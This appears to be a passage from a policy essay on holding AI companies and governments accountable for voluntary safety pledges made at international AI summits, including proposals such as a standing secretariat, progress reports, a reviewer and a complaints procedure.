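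Under the first standard, anyone who governs must answer to voters, at least indirectly. Delegation meets this standard in principle because voters elect a parliament, the parliament supervises a minister, and the minister can dismiss an agent who performs badly. Orchestration breaks this chain because the governor cannot command the intermediary. Governments might also use orchestration to pursue goals outside their mandate. In a summit pledge, the chain breaks at the company. British voters replaced the government that had announced the Seoul commitments, but this gave the new government no additional authority over Mistral.

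Abbott and colleagues reply that voters' control through delegation is "often fictitious", especially when the chain is long. In the American programme for certifying food imports, for example, the chain runs from voters to Congress, the FDA, an accreditation body, a certification body and finally a food facility abroad. Hardly any voter has heard of the certification body, and voters have little influence over it day to day. But if contaminated food reached American shops, Congress could question the FDA, and the FDA could remove the certification body from the programme.

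The reply therefore only narrows the gap between delegation and voluntary arrangements. The reply is more convincing for a foreign signatory such as Zhipu.ai, over which British voters had no control to lose, than for a domestic company that a regulator could supervise through a short chain.

The second standard is that nobody should exercise power without constraint. According to Abbott and colleagues, orchestration does fairly well here because neither the governor nor the intermediary can easily act without the other. Summit pledges constrain governments better than companies. Britain could not have used the Seoul text to shut down a developer, whereas in June 2026 the American government forced two Anthropic models off the market without publishing its evidence. A company that signed the Seoul text values good relations with governments, but it chooses its own risk threshold, tests its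 own model and decides whether to stop.

Bovens would ask whether a forum has enough power to uncover abuses and whether the available sanctions are strong enough to deter them. The Seoul commitments meet neither test. The White House accord of September 2026 does somewhat better on uncovering abuses, because an external auditor must examine each company's controls. However, the auditor reports to the company's own board committee.

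Summit pledges do best on open debate, at least after the signing, because under the Seoul text, companies are expected to explain their choices. Anthropic's revision of its framework in February 2026, for example, led to a real debate, though the company was free to ignore its critics. Critics have much less to discuss when a company publishes no framework.

The debate before a signing is much less open. The Seoul text was published without any drafting history, and the talks on the wording of the Dumfries House Principles were confidential. Private talks may help companies speak frankly about weaknesses in their models, but they also prevent outsiders from learning whether someone proposed a stronger promise and who objected to it.

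### People in countries outside the room

A dangerous model could harm people whose governments had no part in the pledge. Suppose a company releases a model without the safeguards it promised, and someone uses it to start an epidemic that reaches Ghana. The Australian government's list of parties to the Seoul leaders' declaration does not include Ghana, and no company that signed the separate pledge is headquartered there.

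Of all the people with an interest in the promise, Ghanaians would have the least chance of getting an explanation from anyone. They cannot vote out the British or South Korean government for having trusted the company. Their parliament could invite the company's executives to give evidence, but a company with few customers in Ghana could lose little by declining. Victims might sue abroad, but that would be expensive and would come after the harm.

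Inviting more countries has not solved this problem so far. Far more countries endorsed the New Delhi declaration than the Seoul declaration, but the company pledge that accompanied the New Delhi declaration did not cover dangerous models. The Paris Call of November 2026 covers severe risks. In the Dutch government's version, policymakers recognise that laws should make clear who is responsible for large-scale damage, "including where harm crosses borders". For someone in Ghana, this is the most relevant sentence in any of the pledges, though it creates no right to compensation. Sierra Leone is the only African signatory to the Call.

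Campaign groups could speak for people whose governments are absent, but they have had little influence either. Hickok and colleagues describe a "participation paradox", in which summits invite civil society groups to speak on panels but largely exclude them from setting agendas and making decisions. In New Delhi, organisers did not admit civil society groups on the day the Indian prime minister spoke to heads of state and senior executives. Hickok and colleagues also worry that fewer people from the "Global Majority", the regions outside the rich West where more than 80% of humanity lives, will take part when the summit moves to Geneva in 2027.

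### Proposals to repair the summit series

The Swiss hosts raised expectations of a more open meeting in July 2026, when minister Albert Rösti called for a "genuinely multi-stakeholder" process, according to Swissinfo. In *The AI Governance Arms Race*, Csernatoni (2024) criticises "AI summit pageantry" that produces symbolic declarations, and argues that summits should lead to binding international agreements. A treaty could attach consequences to a broken promise, but governments would have to negotiate and ratify it, and the United States has not signed even the voluntary Paris Call. Several smaller changes would be easier.

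A standing secretariat would provide the continuity that Hickok and colleagues find lacking. Switzerland's role as the 2027 host, for instance, was confirmed only at the New Delhi summit. The United Arab Emirates announced that it would host in 2028, but nobody had confirmed this by March 2026. A small permanent office could keep a list of promises and deadlines, collect the evidence and pass both to the next host. It could have written to Mistral in January 2025 to ask when the company would publish its framework.

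The office would need money and staff, and governments would probably argue about who should control it. Csernatoni also warns that too many AI governance bodies already overlap. The hosts could avoid some of these problems by asking the OECD to do the work, since it already publishes company reports under the Hiroshima code. But no Chinese company has joined that scheme, and three of the Seoul signatories are Chinese.

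Progress reports at each summit would oblige companies to explain what they had done about their pledges. The reports would take little effort, but a company could easily fill one with its successes. Bovens distinguishes giving an account from propaganda, and a useful report would have to answer fixed questions, such as whether the company had published a framework and, if not, why. Delegates would also need time to ask follow-up questions. Many signatories might not file reports, since most of the climate initiatives in the UN register filed none for 2025. A host could name the companies that had not reported, but it would risk offending guests it wanted to attract.

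A named reviewer would add the step of judging whether a pledge was kept. Someone needs to do this because people can reasonably disagree about whether IBM and Samsung kept the Seoul promise with their narrower documents. A reviewer with authority from the hosts could settle such questions by rules that everyone knew in advance.

Appointing a reviewer would cost more than collecting reports, because checking anything beyond published documents would require experts and access to confidential information. Some companies might refuse to sign a pledge that came with a reviewer. Hosts would also lose a politically convenient reply, since a minister who receives an official finding that a company has broken its promise can no longer answer that the government expects companies to keep their word.

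A complaints procedure would let people outside the summit report a suspected breach, which the reviewer would then have to raise with the company. The complaint could come from an employee, a customer or Ghana's health ministry. Complaints can also reveal problems that routine checks miss, as they seem to have done with union rights in the factories that the Fair Labor Association audited. The reviewer would need staff to sort serious complaints from weak ones, protection for complainants, and safeguards against companies using the procedure to harass rivals. The whistleblower channels promised in the Paris Call would partly serve as such a procedure, but reports would go to governments, and the text does not require governments to publish what they learn.

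The effect of giving civil society groups seats would depend on where those seats were. A group that helps draft a pledge can make it stronger, but by Bovens's definition that is participation, not accountability. A group that can question companies about their progress reports would be part of a forum in Bovens's sense. Hickok and colleagues have an interest in the proposal because they work for two organisations that might gain seats, the Global Network Initiative and a research centre at an Indian university. They point out that internet governance meetings have long-established procedures for civil society participation. Organisers would still have to decide which groups could claim to speak for the public, pay some groups' travel costs, and exclude groups from sessions on secret material.

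Publicity would be the only penalty that these five repairs imposed on a company. Hosts could add some pressure by having the reviewer send its findings to legislatures, which is the diagonal route that Bovens describes. If the reviewer found that Mistral had published no framework, members of the French and European parliaments could ask the French government and the European Commission what they intended to do. Sending a similar finding about Zhipu.ai to Beijing would probably achieve less. If this arrangement had existed in July 2025, the British MPs who asked about Google could have put an independent finding to the minister, and she would have had to say whether she agreed with it.
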